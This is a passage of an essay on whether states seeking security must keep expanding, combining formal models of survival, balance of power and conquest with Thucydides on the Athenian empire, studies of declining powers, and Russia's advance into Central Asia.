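Suppose the danger in the model returns in every period, and surviving one period does not change the danger in the next. A state with 30 units has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each period, but only about a 0.6 per cent chance of surviving a hundred. To have a 95 per cent chance of surviving all hundred, it must cut the danger in each to about one in 2,000, which takes roughly 76 units. Two governments that agree on the threshold and on the danger can therefore still differ by a factor of two and a half on how much power is enough, because one is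 thinking about the next century and the other about next year.

Over an endless future, any constant danger is eventually fatal, however small. A state that insists on a 95 per cent chance of surviving forever must therefore keep reducing its danger, and to do that it must keep growing. The growth can be slow. One schedule that works is 35 units of power in the first period, plus 20 times the natural logarithm of the period's number. The state then has about 127 units in the hundredth period, 173 in the thousandth and 311 in the millionth. This expansion is unlimited, since the total eventually passes any figure, but it becomes too slow for an observer to consider the state expansionist. Between the 999th period and the thousandth, the state adds only a fiftieth of a unit.

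A state that weighs costs can avoid even this slow growth. Suppose that it receives 50 units of income each period for as long as it survives, that each unit of power costs one unit of income each period, and that it cares about the distant future as much as the present. Its best choice is a constant 40 units of power. At that level, it faces a chance of just under 2 per cent of being destroyed in each period and expects to last about 55 periods. More safety would cost more than the extra periods of survival are worth. But the state still spends four fifths of its income on defence, and if its income doubled to 100, it would spend 90.

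The answer depends heavily on whether the danger keeps coming back at the same strength. If a rival loses interest, or two neighbours slowly learn to trust each other, the danger shrinks without any increase in power. If it shrinks fast enough, a state can have a good chance of lasting indefinitely with the army it already has.

### When others respond

So far the state's neighbours have not responded to its growing strength. Suppose instead that its growth provokes them to arm and form alliances, which reduces the power that protects it from *r* to an effective power of *r*/(1 + 0.05*r*). At 20 units, their response cancels half of the state's power, and at 180 it cancels nine tenths. The state's effective power stays below 20 units however much power it acquires.

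| Goal | Power sought if nobody responds | Power sought if others respond |
|---|---|---|
| A 95 per cent chance of survival | 30 | No amount is enough |
| Survival worth 1,000, each unit costing 1 | 46 (99 per cent survival) | 72 (79 per cent survival) |
| Survival worth 1,000,000, each unit costing 1 | 115 (99.999 per cent survival) | About 2,300 (86 per cent survival) |
| The highest possible chance of survival | No limit | No limit |

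The state with the 95 per cent threshold can never reach it, because the chance of survival never exceeds about 86 per cent. Its goal is bounded, and without provocation it would have stopped at 30 units, but if it keeps trying to get as close to its target as it can, it will now go on acquiring power for ever. A modest goal therefore does not guarantee modest behaviour, and the same difficulty arises in arguments about AI systems with limited goals. The state that weighs costs still stops, but with more power and less safety than before, and if it values survival very highly, it acquires about twenty times as much power.

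The frustrated state could instead lower its target or try to frighten its neighbours less. If it reduced the 0.05 in the formula to 0.02, perhaps through a treaty or by choosing plainly defensive weapons, 75 units of power would give it the 95 per cent chance that no amount of power could give it before. Wolfers's advice to arm while removing the other side's reasons for attacking makes good sense in such a world.

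In this formula more power always helps a little, which favours the expansionist. Suppose instead that effective power is *r*/(1 + (*r*/40)²), so that the neighbours respond weakly at first and then very strongly. The state's highest possible chance of survival is again about 86 per cent, but it reaches this at 40 units, and by 80 units its chance has fallen to about 80 per cent. Even a state that cares only about survival should stop at 40, because the next province would make it less safe. Defensive realists believe that great powers usually face this kind of response and offensive realists doubt it, so the two camps could agree about what states want and still disagree about whether they should expand.

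In *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020), the economic theorists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström studied how military advantages affect the likelihood of war. In one extension of their model, a state that expands its territory today may face a greater risk of conflict later, depending on the circumstances. They also found that making war more costly does not always make it less likely.

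### Half of everything

A formula for provocation leaves out the neighbouring states' own fears and ambitions. In *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (1986), the political scientists Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook modelled all the states at once. In their model, several states divide a fixed total of resources. Each wants as much as it can get but will not risk its existence for more. Any group of states may form an alliance and abandon it whenever they like. The side with more resources always wins, and equal sides cannot defeat each other.

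In this world, a state is perfectly safe once it holds half of the total power, because all the other states combined could only equal it.

Suppose three states, A, B and C, hold 120, 100 and 80 units of power. A and B together could destroy C, but C can offer A 30 units. That would bring A to 150, exactly half the total, and A has good reason to accept. It could not expect to do better by fighting on beside B, because a state with 151 units could defeat the others combined and absorb them one by one, so B would never knowingly help A past half. C therefore survives with 50 units, A is safe, and the campaign ends.

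The limit on A is external. A still wants more, as every state in the model does, but the others stop it. Half is the amount that makes a state safe, and it is also the most that its neighbours can let it have without endangering themselves. This result is reassuring for anyone who fears that competition must end in a single empire, because the states may all survive even though all are greedy and none can trust the others.

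In *The Balance of Power* (1989), Ordeshook, Niou and Rose developed the theory and distinguished two kinds of stability. A system is stable if no state faces the loss of its sovereignty. Resources are stable if the distribution of wealth and power changes only because some economies do better than others. They concluded that both kinds are possible. C's payment to A shows why the distinction is useful, because C kept its sovereignty but lost more than a third of what it owned. Under anarchy, no court enforces treaties, so these bargains might not hold. In *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook later modeled a system without outside enforcement and asked when a balance of power or collective security could still protect every state.

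The 1989 book includes economic growth, which means that a state with half of the total can later fall below it. If A starts with half and its economy grows by 2 per cent a year while everyone else's grows by 3, A has less than 48 per cent after ten years, and the rest could destroy it if they united. To stay safe, A would have to grow faster, slow its neighbours down or take something from them.

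The rule about who wins a war matters even more. If luck plays any part, a state with half of all power may lose to an equally strong coalition, so holding half no longer guarantees its security.

### How decisive is fighting?

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), the economist Jack Hirshleifer dropped the assumption that the stronger side always wins everything. He wanted to know how long rivals could coexist under anarchy, each holding something of its own. In his model, rivals divide their efforts between using the resources they hold and fighting to keep or enlarge them. The analysis applies well beyond states, and his examples include gang warfare in Chicago during Prohibition, gold miners fighting off claim jumpers, and male elephant seals.

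Decisiveness measures how strongly an advantage in fighting effort turns into an advantage in results. A contestant that fights twice as hard as its rival wins twice as much if decisiveness is 1, about 1.4 times as much if it is 0.5, and four times as much if it is 2. Hirshleifer found that anarchy lasts only if returns to fighting diminish strongly, so that decisiveness is low enough, and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to stay alive.

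The case of two equal contestants shows how the conditions work together. If decisiveness is *m*, each contestant ends up devoting a share *m*/(2 − *m*) of its resources to fighting. This share is a third when *m* is 0.5 and more than four fifths when *m* is 0.9, and it approaches 100% as *m* approaches 1. Suppose each contestant has 100 units of resources and needs an income of 20 to live. When *m* is 0.5, each has about 67 units left for production, which is more than enough. When *m* is 0.9, each has only about 18, so the arrangement collapses even though neither side has beaten the other.

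When anarchy breaks down, it may give way to hierarchy, in which somebody rules, or to what Hirshleifer calls amorphy, in which nobody tries to hold anything. Fish in the open sea live in amorphy because their food moves about too much to be worth defending. Among states, hierarchy is the more likely danger. Where fighting is decisive, small advantages keep turning into larger ones until one state has everything, so a state cannot stop at moderate power even if that is all it wants. Where fighting is indecisive, a state that falls slightly behind loses only slightly, so it can safely stop seeking more power.

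Hirshleifer treated each contestant as a single decision-maker. *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) instead treats contestants as groups whose members would each rather let the others do the fighting. Anarchy can then survive even when decisiveness is above 1, although it becomes less stable as decisiveness rises. Each group would fight harder if its members could agree to, and their failure to agree helps all the groups survive. This restraint is similar to the one Wolfers saw in democracies, whose moderation he attributed to reluctant taxpayers.

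### When conquest runs on to a single winner

Neither result explains in what order states would fight, or what a weak state should do when it sees a strong one growing. *The Strategy of Conquest* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch, 2017) models these choices as a game among rulers, each of whom has a kingdom with some resources and can attack only neighbours. The loser of a war is eliminated, and the winner takes over the loser's whole kingdom, including its borders, and so may gain new neighbours to attack. The next ruler to move is chosen at random, and the game ends when every remaining ruler chooses peace or only one is left.

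In the formula that the three economists use most, a ruler with resources *x* who fights one with resources *y* wins with probability *x*^γ/(*x*^γ + *y*^γ), where γ (gamma) represents decisiveness. If γ is above 1, the richer side gains on average from fighting. For example, if two rulers have 60 and 40 units and γ is 2, the richer one wins about 69 per cent of the time. The winner gets all 100 units, so the richer ruler ends up with 69 on average, more than the 60 it started with. When γ is 0.5, it wins only 55 per cent of the time, so on average it loses by fighting and the poorer ruler gains.

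The value of γ also determines whether a ruler does better by attacking or by waiting. One of three equal rulers could attack the other two in turn, or let them fight each other and then face the winner, who would be twice its size. When γ is 2, attacking both in turn succeeds 40 per cent of the time and waiting succeeds 20 per cent of the time. When γ is 0.5, attacking succeeds about 29 per cent of the time and waiting about 41 per cent.

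The main result is that when γ is above 1, every ruler, even the poorest, attacks at the first opportunity as long as three or more kingdoms remain and chains of neighbours connect them all. The wars continue until one ruler owns everything. The proof begins with the richest ruler, who can always order its conquests so that each opponent is weaker than it is. Each war is profitable on average, and delay only allows somebody else to grow, so this ruler will fight to the end. A weak ruler can work out that an attack is coming sooner or later and that its enemies will be larger by then, so it also attacks now, although its chances may be terrible. As γ grows, the probability that a weak ruler ends up as the winner falls towards zero.

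The rulers in this model want resources and value safety only because they must survive to have any, so the result does not prove Hobbes's case for anticipation. Rulers who cared only about survival would behave differently if they could trust one another. Three equal rulers are certain to survive if they all stay at home, while one who attacks the other two has a 40 per cent chance of surviving when γ is 2. Peace is therefore far better for such a ruler unless it expects another to start a war. The model gives some support to Wolfers's suspicion that endless competition requires a greedy state or the belief that one exists.

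The 2021 version by Dziubinski and colleagues compares these wars with the rise of the first Chinese empire. The kingdom that eventually wins grows slowly and uncertainly at first, and then very fast. Qin fought its neighbours for generations, then conquered its last six major rivals in about a decade, finishing in 221 BC. In the model the winner is safe because the game ends once nobody is left to attack it. But the Qin dynasty fell to rebels within fifteen years, which fits Wolfers's remark that a world ruler's fears would be "internalized" better than it fits the model.

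When γ is below 1, peace can last because every ruler sees that a first war would set off a series of others, and none wants to take part in the whole series. Dziubiński and colleagues calculated the outcome for thousands of randomly generated sets of kingdoms and found that peace was more common when the kingdoms were similar in size. But if one ruler becomes rich enough, all the others have reason to fight for that ruler's kingdom, and the wars again continue until one winner remains. A ruler who accumulates resources to be safe could therefore provoke the very attack they were meant to prevent.

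The three economists could not find clear evidence of which sort of world real states live in. They cite the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who thought that in the wars of his time an army twice the size of its opponent almost never lost. If he was right, γ was high, since an army with a two-to-one advantage wins 80 per cent of the time when γ is 2 and about 94 per cent when it is 4. But his observation was about battles, and large countries have often lost wars to smaller ones that cared more about the result.

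Under the same formula, half of the world's resources gives a state only fragile safety. A state that wants a 95 per cent chance of defeating all the others combined needs about 68 per cent of those resources when γ is 4, about 81 per cent when it is 2, and 95 per cent when it is 1. While a state was rising from half to two thirds, its neighbours would have strong reason to try to stop it.

Alliances can restore the older result. If γ is large and threatened rulers may pool their resources freely, one ruler takes over everything only if it starts with more than half of the total. But this defence can fail because of geography. In a row of nine kingdoms where the middle one has 5 units and each of the others has 1, the middle kingdom holds only 38 per cent of the total but separates its opponents into two groups of four. If allies must be able to reach one another without crossing the attacker's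 territory, neither group can match it, and it can conquer one side and then the other.

The basic model also leaves out the resources that wars destroy. If each war destroys a fifth of the two sides' combined resources, a ruler with 100 units gains nothing by attacking one with fewer than 25, because even a certain victory would leave it poorer. It also has little reason to attack a ruler nearly as strong as itself, since it would win only slightly more than half the time, so the tempting victims are those in between.

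A poor country may therefore survive because it is poor, and it may protect its neighbours too. Dziubiński and colleagues give the example of two large kingdoms, with 10 and 9 units of resources, that can reach each other only through a small one. With γ at 16 and a fifth of all resources lost in each war, the large kingdoms leave the small one alone as long as it has less than about 1.79 units, so they never fight each other. If it grows richer, one of them attacks. But destruction can also make war more likely. Heavy losses can make a chain of later wars unprofitable, and rulers may be more willing to launch a first attack if they no longer fear that it will lead to a fight to the finish.

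## Is an empire, once held, too dangerous to give up?

The rulers in the game of conquering kingdoms can attack or stay at peace, but they cannot give a kingdom back. Real states can, and a state that wanted only safety would presumably give up any possession that brought it more danger than protection. But Athenian speakers in the fifth century BC famously argued that giving up an empire could itself be dangerous. If they were right, expansion is hard to reverse whatever caused it, and even a state that took an empire out of greed may keep it out of fear.

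When the Persians invaded in 480 BC, the Athenians abandoned their city, boarded their ships and did more than any other Greeks to defeat the Persians at sea. Many cities on the Aegean islands and coasts then joined Athens in an alliance to continue the war. Within a few decades, most of these allies had become subjects of an Athenian empire, which they paid tribute to and could not leave. Sparta, the strongest Greek power on land, went to war with Athens in 431 BC. The war lasted until 404, interrupted by an uneasy truce.

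Thucydides, an Athenian general, recorded the arguments for the empire in his *History of the Peloponnesian War*. He kept as close as he could to the general sense of what the speakers had said but wrote the speeches in his own words, so he may have made some of their arguments sharper than they were.

### Three defences of the empire

The first defence comes from Athenian envoys in Sparta in 432 BC, when Sparta's allies were pressing for war. The envoys said that Athens had built its empire out of fear, honour and interest, with fear of Persia coming first. Later, when most of its own allies hated Athens and some had already revolted, it no longer seemed safe to give up the empire, because every city that left would have gone over to Sparta. They added that the Spartans would have done the same if they had had to choose between ruling and being in danger.

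Their point about defectors is serious. Suppose Athens has 60 units of power and Sparta 50, and Athens releases a city that provides 6 of its units. Athens still leads 54 to 50 if the city stays neutral, but trails 56 to 54 if the city joins Sparta. Giving up a possession can therefore shift the balance of power by twice what the possession was worth, but only if a rival gains it.

Pericles, the leading Athenian statesman, gave the second defence in 430 BC. The Spartans had ravaged the farmland around Athens twice, plague was killing people inside the walls, and the Athenians had sent envoys to ask for peace. Pericles told them that they could no longer step back from their empire, which was by now a tyranny: "to take it perhaps was wrong, but to let it go is unsafe." Ruling other Greeks had made Athens hated, and he feared they would take revenge if it gave up the empire.

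Pericles warned the Athenians that their empire was dangerous to give up, but much of the same speech is about glory. He told them that hatred is short-lived, while the fame of having ruled more Greeks than any other Greek city would last. If he was right about hatred, the danger of giving up the empire should also have faded with time.

His argument also leaves out the danger of keeping the empire. Letting go may be unsafe, but each year of tyranny brings new grievances and new chances of revolt. Suppose giving up an empire carries a one-time 10 per cent risk of disaster, while keeping it carries a 2 per cent risk every year. Giving it up is five times as risky in the first year, but after six years the accumulated risk of keeping it is more than 11 per cent. An assembly that considers only the coming year's risk will therefore vote to keep the empire every time.

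Pericles thought Athens could not safely give up its empire, but he saw no need to enlarge it. According to Thucydides, he advised the Athenians to bide their time, look after the navy, avoid adding to the empire during the war and do nothing to risk the city itself.

Alcibiades, an ambitious younger politician, went further in 415 BC. Segesta, an allied city in Sicily, had asked for help against a neighbour, and he wanted Athens to send a large fleet and bring down Syracuse, the strongest city on the island. In Thucydides' version of his speech, he says that the Athenians "cannot fix the exact point at which our empire shall stop". He argues that they must scheme to extend it, because they risk being ruled by others if they stop ruling.

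The danger of being ruled by others is at most a reason for Athens to keep the subjects it already had. To justify invading Sicily, Alcibiades also needs the premise that an empire that stops growing will start to shrink. He gives two reasons for it. First, he says Athens won its empire by helping anyone who asked, and if it began to choose whom to help, it would gain little and put its existing conquests at risk. Second, he argues that a city used to activity would wear itself out in idleness and lose its skill at war, while constant fighting would keep it in practice. He does not argue that Athens must keep expanding because each new conquest creates another border to defend.

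Both grounds have some merit. Subjects who are thinking of revolt watch how their rulers treat friends and enemies elsewhere. But a single defeat can destroy a reputation for winning, so an empire that depends on that reputation has a reason to avoid large gambles. The remark about the "exact point" proves less than it seems to, because a driver who cannot say exactly what speed is too fast for an icy road can still slow down. Alcibiades also told the assembly that success would probably make Athens master of all Greece, which is a strange promise if the Athenians were only trying to avoid subjection.

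### Nicias and the Sicilian expedition

Nicias, an older general who had negotiated the truce with Sparta, opposed the expedition without questioning the empire. He told the Athenians that they should not reach for a second empire before they had secured the first. Some of their subjects in the north had been in revolt for years, and Sparta would take advantage of any disaster. Even if Athens conquered the Sicilians, he said, they were too many and too far away to govern. In reply to the argument from reputation, he said that the Sicilian Greeks would fear Athens most if its fleet never came, because people admire what is distant and untested.

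Nicias and Alcibiades both claimed to be protecting what Athens had. They disagreed about whether Athens would be safer with Sicily or without it, the question that later divided defensive from offensive realists.

After losing the debate, Nicias exaggerated the size of the force Athens would need, hoping to discourage the assembly, but it voted him everything he asked for. Over the next two years Athens and its allies sent more than 200 warships, and by the end of 413 BC they had lost nearly all the ships and men. The Syracusans executed Nicias. Alcibiades had defected to Sparta after his enemies in Athens charged him with impiety, and he had advised the Spartans to send help to Syracuse.

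Thucydides blamed the disaster less on the Athenians' misjudging the strength of the opposition than on their failure to support the expedition properly once it had left, because politicians at home were fighting over who would lead the city. Better management might have won the campaign, but it would not have answered Nicias's warning that the island would be hard to hold afterwards.

Athens's endurance after its defeat in Sicily counts more heavily against Alcibiades. If the city had needed to keep growing to survive, a defeat on that scale should have finished it. Yet by Thucydides's count, it held out eight more years against Sparta, Sicilian reinforcements, a Persian prince who paid for the enemy's fleet, and most of its own allies, who had revolted. Thucydides thought it surrendered only because its citizens had turned on one another. A city with such reserves could have survived without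 attacking Sicily in 415.

### Compulsion or daring

The envoys said that anyone in their position would have done what Athens did. Readers of Thucydides disagree about whether he believed them.

Forde (1986), in *Thucydides on the Causes of Athenian Imperialism*, traces the empire to the Athenian character, above all to what speakers in the *History* call *tolma*, or daring. Corinth and Corcyra were also seafaring cities, but neither behaved like Athens. Forde thinks the difference came from the evacuation of 480 BC, when the Athenians left behind their homes, temples and ancestral graves, which to Greeks were very nearly the city itself. Having lost them and won anyway, the Athenians discovered how much human power could do without the gods or the land, and shed many of the restraints that piety placed on other Greeks. According to Thucydides, the other cities were alarmed even then, as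 much by this new daring as by the size of the Athenian fleet.

The other half of Forde's explanation is *eros*, or passionate desire. Pericles urged the citizens to become lovers of their city, which Forde reads as an attempt to bind together people who had given up older forms of loyalty. Thucydides uses the same word when the assembly votes for the Sicilian expedition. He says a passion to sail came over everyone, and those who still had doubts kept quiet. The young wanted to see distant places, and the common people wanted pay that would never run out. Only the older men seem to have thought mainly about safety, and they believed so large a force could come to no harm.

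On this reading, Alcibiades's talk of danger gave the Athenians a respectable reason for something they already wanted. But Forde thinks every people has the impulse to empire, and that Athens was unusual in having released it. He takes seriously a speech by the Athenian Diodotus, who says that all human beings feel such passions and that they most desire freedom and rule over others. Although Forde allows that the Athenians also valued the empire as a guardian of their freedom, his account is closer to Morgenthau's desire to dominate than to Herz's security dilemma. Unlike Morgenthau, he thinks law, custom and religion can restrain that desire for a long time.

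Joho (2022), in *Style and Necessity in Thucydides*, gives necessity more weight. Thucydides prefers abstract nouns and impersonal verbs in his most analytical passages, so that power "grows" and events "happen" with nobody clearly in charge. Joho takes this style as a sign of what Thucydides thought about causes. In Joho's account, the Athenians wanted to consolidate their power after the Persian Wars and did not plan to subject their allies, but developments largely outside their control left them to choose between ruling and being ruled. Joho still leaves room for decisions, and his chief example is Pericles, who understood these pressures and could resist them.

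A reviewer in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review objected that Joho relies too heavily on the envoys, who were defending Athens when they claimed it had acted under compulsion. Other speakers at the same meeting describe the Athenians as restless, energetic and responsible for what they do. Similar caution is fair when any state accused of aggression says it was compelled.

Low (2024), in *The Origins of the Peloponnesian War*, suggests a position between these views. Building on work by the political theorist Seth Jaffe, she argues that necessity in Thucydides is often a feeling of compulsion that depends on what a city believes. The Athenians felt compelled to keep their power, while the Spartans, who lived under the same anarchy, felt bound by justice, religion and treaties. Low also points to Thucydides's account of civil war in Corcyra, where people could badly underestimate how much choice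 they had and still act on that belief. Pericles's claim that giving up the empire was unsafe may have been a sincere and widely shared belief of this kind, so it needs checking against events.

### Athens without its empire

Athens's defeat in 404 BC tested the claim that an empire is too dangerous to give up. A Spartan admiral had destroyed the last Athenian fleet the year before, cutting off the imported grain the city depended on, and people were starving to death. The Athenians had killed or enslaved the populations of several small cities during the war, and they expected the same treatment.

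Livius' *Xenophon on the surrender of Athens* reproduces Xenophon's account of the peace talks. Xenophon was an Athenian historian who lived through the siege. At a congress in Sparta, many Greek states, led by Corinth and Thebes, opposed any peace and said Athens should be destroyed. The Spartans refused, saying they would not enslave a Greek city that had done so much for Greece at the time of its greatest danger. Athens lost its empire and had to pull down its long walls and the walls of its port, give up all but a dozen warships, and follow Sparta's lead in foreign policy. Sparta's allies demolished the walls to the music of flute girls and thought freedom for Greece had begun.

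Pericles was right about the hatred. Corinth and Thebes wanted the revenge he had warned of, and Athens escaped it because Sparta, its main enemy, decided to spare the city. Many historians suspect that the Spartans had a less noble motive than the one they gave, and that they wanted to keep Athens as a counterweight to Thebes, which was growing stronger.

The Athenians held on to their empire until they were starving, without ships or allies, and facing enemies they had fought for a generation. These were about the worst conditions in which a state could lose an empire, yet the city survived. The Spartans backed a small group of Athenian oligarchs who killed some 1,500 people, but the democracy returned in 403 BC. In 395 Thebes and Corinth, which had wanted to wipe Athens out nine years earlier, fought beside it against Sparta. They had evidently feared Athenian power more than they hated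 Athenians, and once that power was gone, they feared Sparta. The Athenians soon rebuilt their walls, partly with Persian money.

We can't tell from this what would have happened if Athens had released its subjects in 431, as Sparta demanded just before the war. Pericles argued then that giving way even on a small point would only bring a larger demand. He could have been right. Sparta might have behaved better or worse toward a weaker Athens that still had its walls and fleet than it did in 404.

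### Great powers that cut back

One city's survival cannot settle the question. In *Graceful Decline?*, MacDonald and Parent (2011) compared 18 cases of "acute relative decline" since 1870. They counted a case when a great power fell at least one place in the ranking of great powers by share of world economic output and stayed down for at least five years. They wanted to know whether such states retrench, meaning that they cut military spending, shift burdens to allies and avoid confrontations, or whether they cling to their commitments or even start a war before they weaken further.

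Declining great powers retrenched in 11 to 15 of the 18 cases (61 to 83 per cent) that MacDonald and Parent examine in *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, a Belfer Center research summary. Over five years, the declining powers cut their military personnel by an average of 0.8 per cent, while other great powers added 2.1 per cent. Their military spending rose by 2.2 per cent, compared with 8.4 per cent for the others. They were also about a quarter less likely to start a dispute with another state. War broke out near the moment of decline in one to four cases. Democracies and autocracies were about equally likely to cut back, and the states that were falling fastest cut back most.

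States that retrenched regained their former rank fairly often, in six of 15 cases, while none of the states that did not retrench regained theirs. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because if 15 states retrenched, only three did not. Even if each of those three had had the same 40 per cent chance of recovery, all three would have failed about one time in five.

A believer in Pericles could also object that these states mostly gave up little. Letting spending grow more slowly than a rival's is a modest retreat. Britain is the declining power more often than any other state, yet it took control of Egypt and large parts of Africa in the decades after 1870. The figures are therefore better evidence against Alcibiades than against Pericles. They show that great powers can stop increasing their efforts and refuse quarrels without rivals attacking them, but they provide less evidence about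 what happens when powers hand over territory.

MacDonald and Parent's book *Twilight of the Titans* (2018) reduced the list to 16 cases and added detailed histories of Britain, France and Russia between the 1870s and the 1920s. It concluded that rising states are not generally tempted to attack a weakening rival, partly because weakening states take care to avoid fights. Defense One's *What Other Countries' Experience Tells America About Its Decline* (2018) reviewed the book favourably but raised two problems with its cases. First, Britain is the declining state in six of the 16 and Germany the rising one in eight, so the results may depend a good deal on how those two countries behaved. Second, losing first place differs from slipping from third to fifth, because the leading state sets rules that other states must live with.

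Zelikow (2019), in *Decline or Renewal?*, agreed with the argument of MacDonald and Parent's book but disliked its measure of decline, which was economic output alone. By that measure, the United States has not declined since 1870, nor has China since it joined the list of great powers in 1950. Zelikow thought this would surprise anyone who had studied the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, or American foreign policy in the 1970s. He would have preferred to select periods when a country's own leaders believed it was declining and argued about what to do, since people act on their beliefs about decline. The missing Chinese cases are mixed. During the famine China broke with the Soviet Union and attacked India, but after the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution it reduced its risks by befriending the United States. Zelikow still expected that a list of cases three times as long would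 support the book's argument.

He saw more danger in a retreat that succeeded. After its defeat by Japan in 1905, Russia pulled back in East Asia, settled its old rivalry with Britain and quickly rebuilt its economy and army. The recovery made Russian leaders more willing to stand firm in the Balkans, and it frightened Germany. In July 1914, on the evening after he had promised to back Austria-Hungary, the German chancellor worried about how fast Russian power was growing. Russia had retreated safely, but the strength it regained helped bring on a war that destroyed the Russian monarchy.

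Other evidence seems to contradict all of this. *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (Beckley 2023) examines great powers of the past 150 years that grew very fast and then slowed for a long time. Beckley later wrote that none of them "mellowed out". Most became more repressive at home and more aggressive abroad, trying to restart their rise. In Foreign Policy's *China Is a Declining Power*, he and Hal Brands cite the historian Donald Kagan, who thought Athens grew more belligerent before the Peloponnesian War because it feared losing its naval lead.

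The two sets of cases differ because a state whose growth slows sharply can still keep its rank, while one growing at its usual pace can lose rank to a faster-growing state. Beckley's states had recently expected a much greater future and took risks to get it back. MacDonald and Parent's states more often had a position to protect. If both findings are correct, disappointment may be a stronger cause of expansion than weakness, and a declining power is most dangerous when it still thinks one bold move could reverse its decline.

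### Giving up colonies and satellites

The end of the European empires is a more direct test of Pericles's claim, because the imperial states gave up territory. Britain left India in 1947 and most of its African colonies between 1957 and 1968, and by the end of 1971 it had withdrawn its main forces from east of Suez. No former subject attacked Britain in revenge. Britain had nuclear weapons and an American alliance, and the countries it left mostly wanted trade, aid and their own borders. But some of the haste harmed other people, and at least several hundred thousand died in the partition of India.

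France tried harder to stay. It fought in Indochina until 1954 and in Algeria from 1954 to 1962, and trying to keep Algeria came much closer to destroying the French state than leaving did. In May 1958 a revolt by settlers and army officers in Algiers brought down the Fourth Republic. In 1961 four generals tried to overthrow Charles de Gaulle because he was preparing to withdraw. Once Algeria was independent, the threat to the government faded within a few years. France had been in more danger from citizens who refused to give up Algeria than from the people it ruled, the group Pericles had worried about in Athens's empire.

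The Soviet withdrawal from Eastern Europe is the best modern case for Pericles's view that an empire is dangerous to give up. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev let the region's communist governments fall without sending in troops. The Baltic republics and others inside the Soviet Union pressed for independence with growing confidence, and in December 1991 the Union dissolved. These events fit the warning that one concession would lead to another.

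Besides the withdrawal, a failing economy and the republics' own grievances helped bring down the Soviet Union. No foreign power invaded, and Russia kept its independence, most of the territory and all of the nuclear weapons, including those it collected from the other republics. Whether giving up the empire proved fatal depends on whether the aim was to protect the Union or the people living in it. Later events also suggest that Russia was not satisfied with what it had kept. It seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion of Ukraine in 2022, once it was stronger and its leaders regretted what they had lost.

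### When is it safe to leave?

The Athenian envoys feared that the cities they released would join Sparta, and this may matter most. Haynes (2012), in *Decline and Devotion*, argues that a declining state withdraws voluntarily from a region only when it has a successor that sees the same threats and is strong enough to keep order there. Parent, in *Retrenchment and Regional Tradeoffs*, cites Haynes's later work, which argues that such states should leave sooner when a successor is available, and faster where the region matters less to their own security. Britain could leave the Persian Gulf partly because the United States shared its main interests there. Athens had no such successor, and any city it lost to Sparta would have strengthened Sparta as well as weakening Athens.

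Eastern Europe, which Haynes includes among his tests, is harder to explain this way. Several of the countries the Soviet Union released joined NATO, the alliance it had spent forty years preparing to fight. Gorbachev could accept the risk because nuclear weapons protected the Soviet homeland whatever happened in Poland.

A state also needs to be able to live without what it gives up, which is easier if it can get the same goods through trade. Athens fed itself with imported grain, and losing control of the sea meant starvation within months. Britain also imported much of its food, but it could buy wheat from an independent Canada or Australia.

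The Texas National Security Review's *Rising Power Strategies toward Declining States* summarises the political scientist Joshua Shifrinson's theory that a rising state's treatment of a declining one depends on whether the declining state would be a useful ally and whether it can still defend itself. A rising state will prop up a useful but weak neighbour to stop it collapsing. It will be tempted to finish off one that is weak and useless, and will act more cautiously against one that can fight back. In 404 BC Athens could not defend itself, so its fate depended on whether Sparta had a use for it. A state that gives up its empire while it still has an army, walls and something to offer does not have to rely on its enemy's judgement in this way.

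When an empire withdraws, the people in most danger are often those it leaves behind. After France withdrew from Algeria in 1962, Algerians killed many thousands of harkis, Algerian soldiers who had served France. The French government had ordered its officers not to bring them to France.

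## Does every gain create something new to defend?

Alcibiades wanted Athens to keep growing for the sake of its reputation and fighting skill. A more common argument for expansion is that a state must guard what it already holds, so each gain gives it a new border to defend. Wolfers described a well-known and "portentous" pattern in which states demand bases and security zones to protect earlier acquisitions, and then the bases and zones become values that need protection too. He wrote that this process, pushed to its logical conclusion, "does not stop short of world domination", though he did not say how often states push it that far.

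### How a buffer becomes a possession

Suppose a state has a province on an open plain that a hostile army can reach in a day. It occupies a strip of land beyond the province, so that attackers have further to travel. At first the strip is useful only as an obstacle. But the troops there need roads and supplies, traders and settlers follow them, and some local leaders take the state's side and would be in danger if it left. After twenty years, the government has citizens, investments and friends in a place it once thought expendable. It now wants to protect the strip for its own sake, and looks for another strip beyond it.

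The process can stop at any of these steps. A state can keep its buffer empty, or let a neutral country serve as one. It may also care less about each new strip than about the last. Suppose the home province is worth 1,000 units, and each buffer takes 20 units of resources to secure and removes a one-in-ten danger of losing the land just behind it. The first buffer saves 100 units on average, so it is worth having. If settlement makes that buffer worth 300, a second saves 30 and is still worth having. If the second comes to be worth 90, a third would save only 9, so a sensible government stops. A state always has a reason to add another buffer only if its people come to value each new strip about as highly as the old homeland, or if new buffers take very few resources to secure.

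A state that expands has a longer border to defend, but its area usually grows faster than its border. If a roughly circular territory doubles in radius, its border doubles and its area quadruples, so the state has twice as much land to support each kilometre of border. This helps only if the new land produces revenue, and the land that states take as a buffer is often desert or mountain, which produces little.

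### Russia looks for a line

At the start of the 1820s, the southern frontier of Russia's Asian empire was a chain of forts along the Ural and Irtysh rivers. The historian Alexander Morrison writes in *The Russian Conquest of Central Asia* that by the early 1900s the frontier had moved almost 1,800 miles south and the tsar had gained perhaps six million subjects.

In 1853 Russian troops captured a fortress on the lower Syr Darya river from the khanate of Khoqand. They then tried to hold a line of forts across some of the most barren land on the steppe. Morrison (2014), in *Killing the 'Cotton Canard' and getting rid of the 'Great Game'*, describes this line as a trap. By the early 1860s, the only way out seemed to be to conquer the farmland around Tashkent, which could feed the garrisons.

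In 1863 Tsar Alexander II approved a plan to join these forts to another Russian line further east. His war minister, Dmitri Miliutin, put the new frontier on the crest of the Qara-Tau mountains, which he had never seen. He assured a governor that Russia was not broadening its frontiers but "restricting their extent". In June 1864 Russian columns took the towns of Aulie-Ata and Turkestan. Morrison (2014) reports in *Russia, Khoqand, and the Search for a “Natural” Frontier, 1863–1865* that the mountains between them proved hard to cross and short of water, and that the only road linking the towns ran through Chimkent, which Khoqand still held. General Mikhail Cherniaev, who had commanded one of the columns, captured Chimkent in September.

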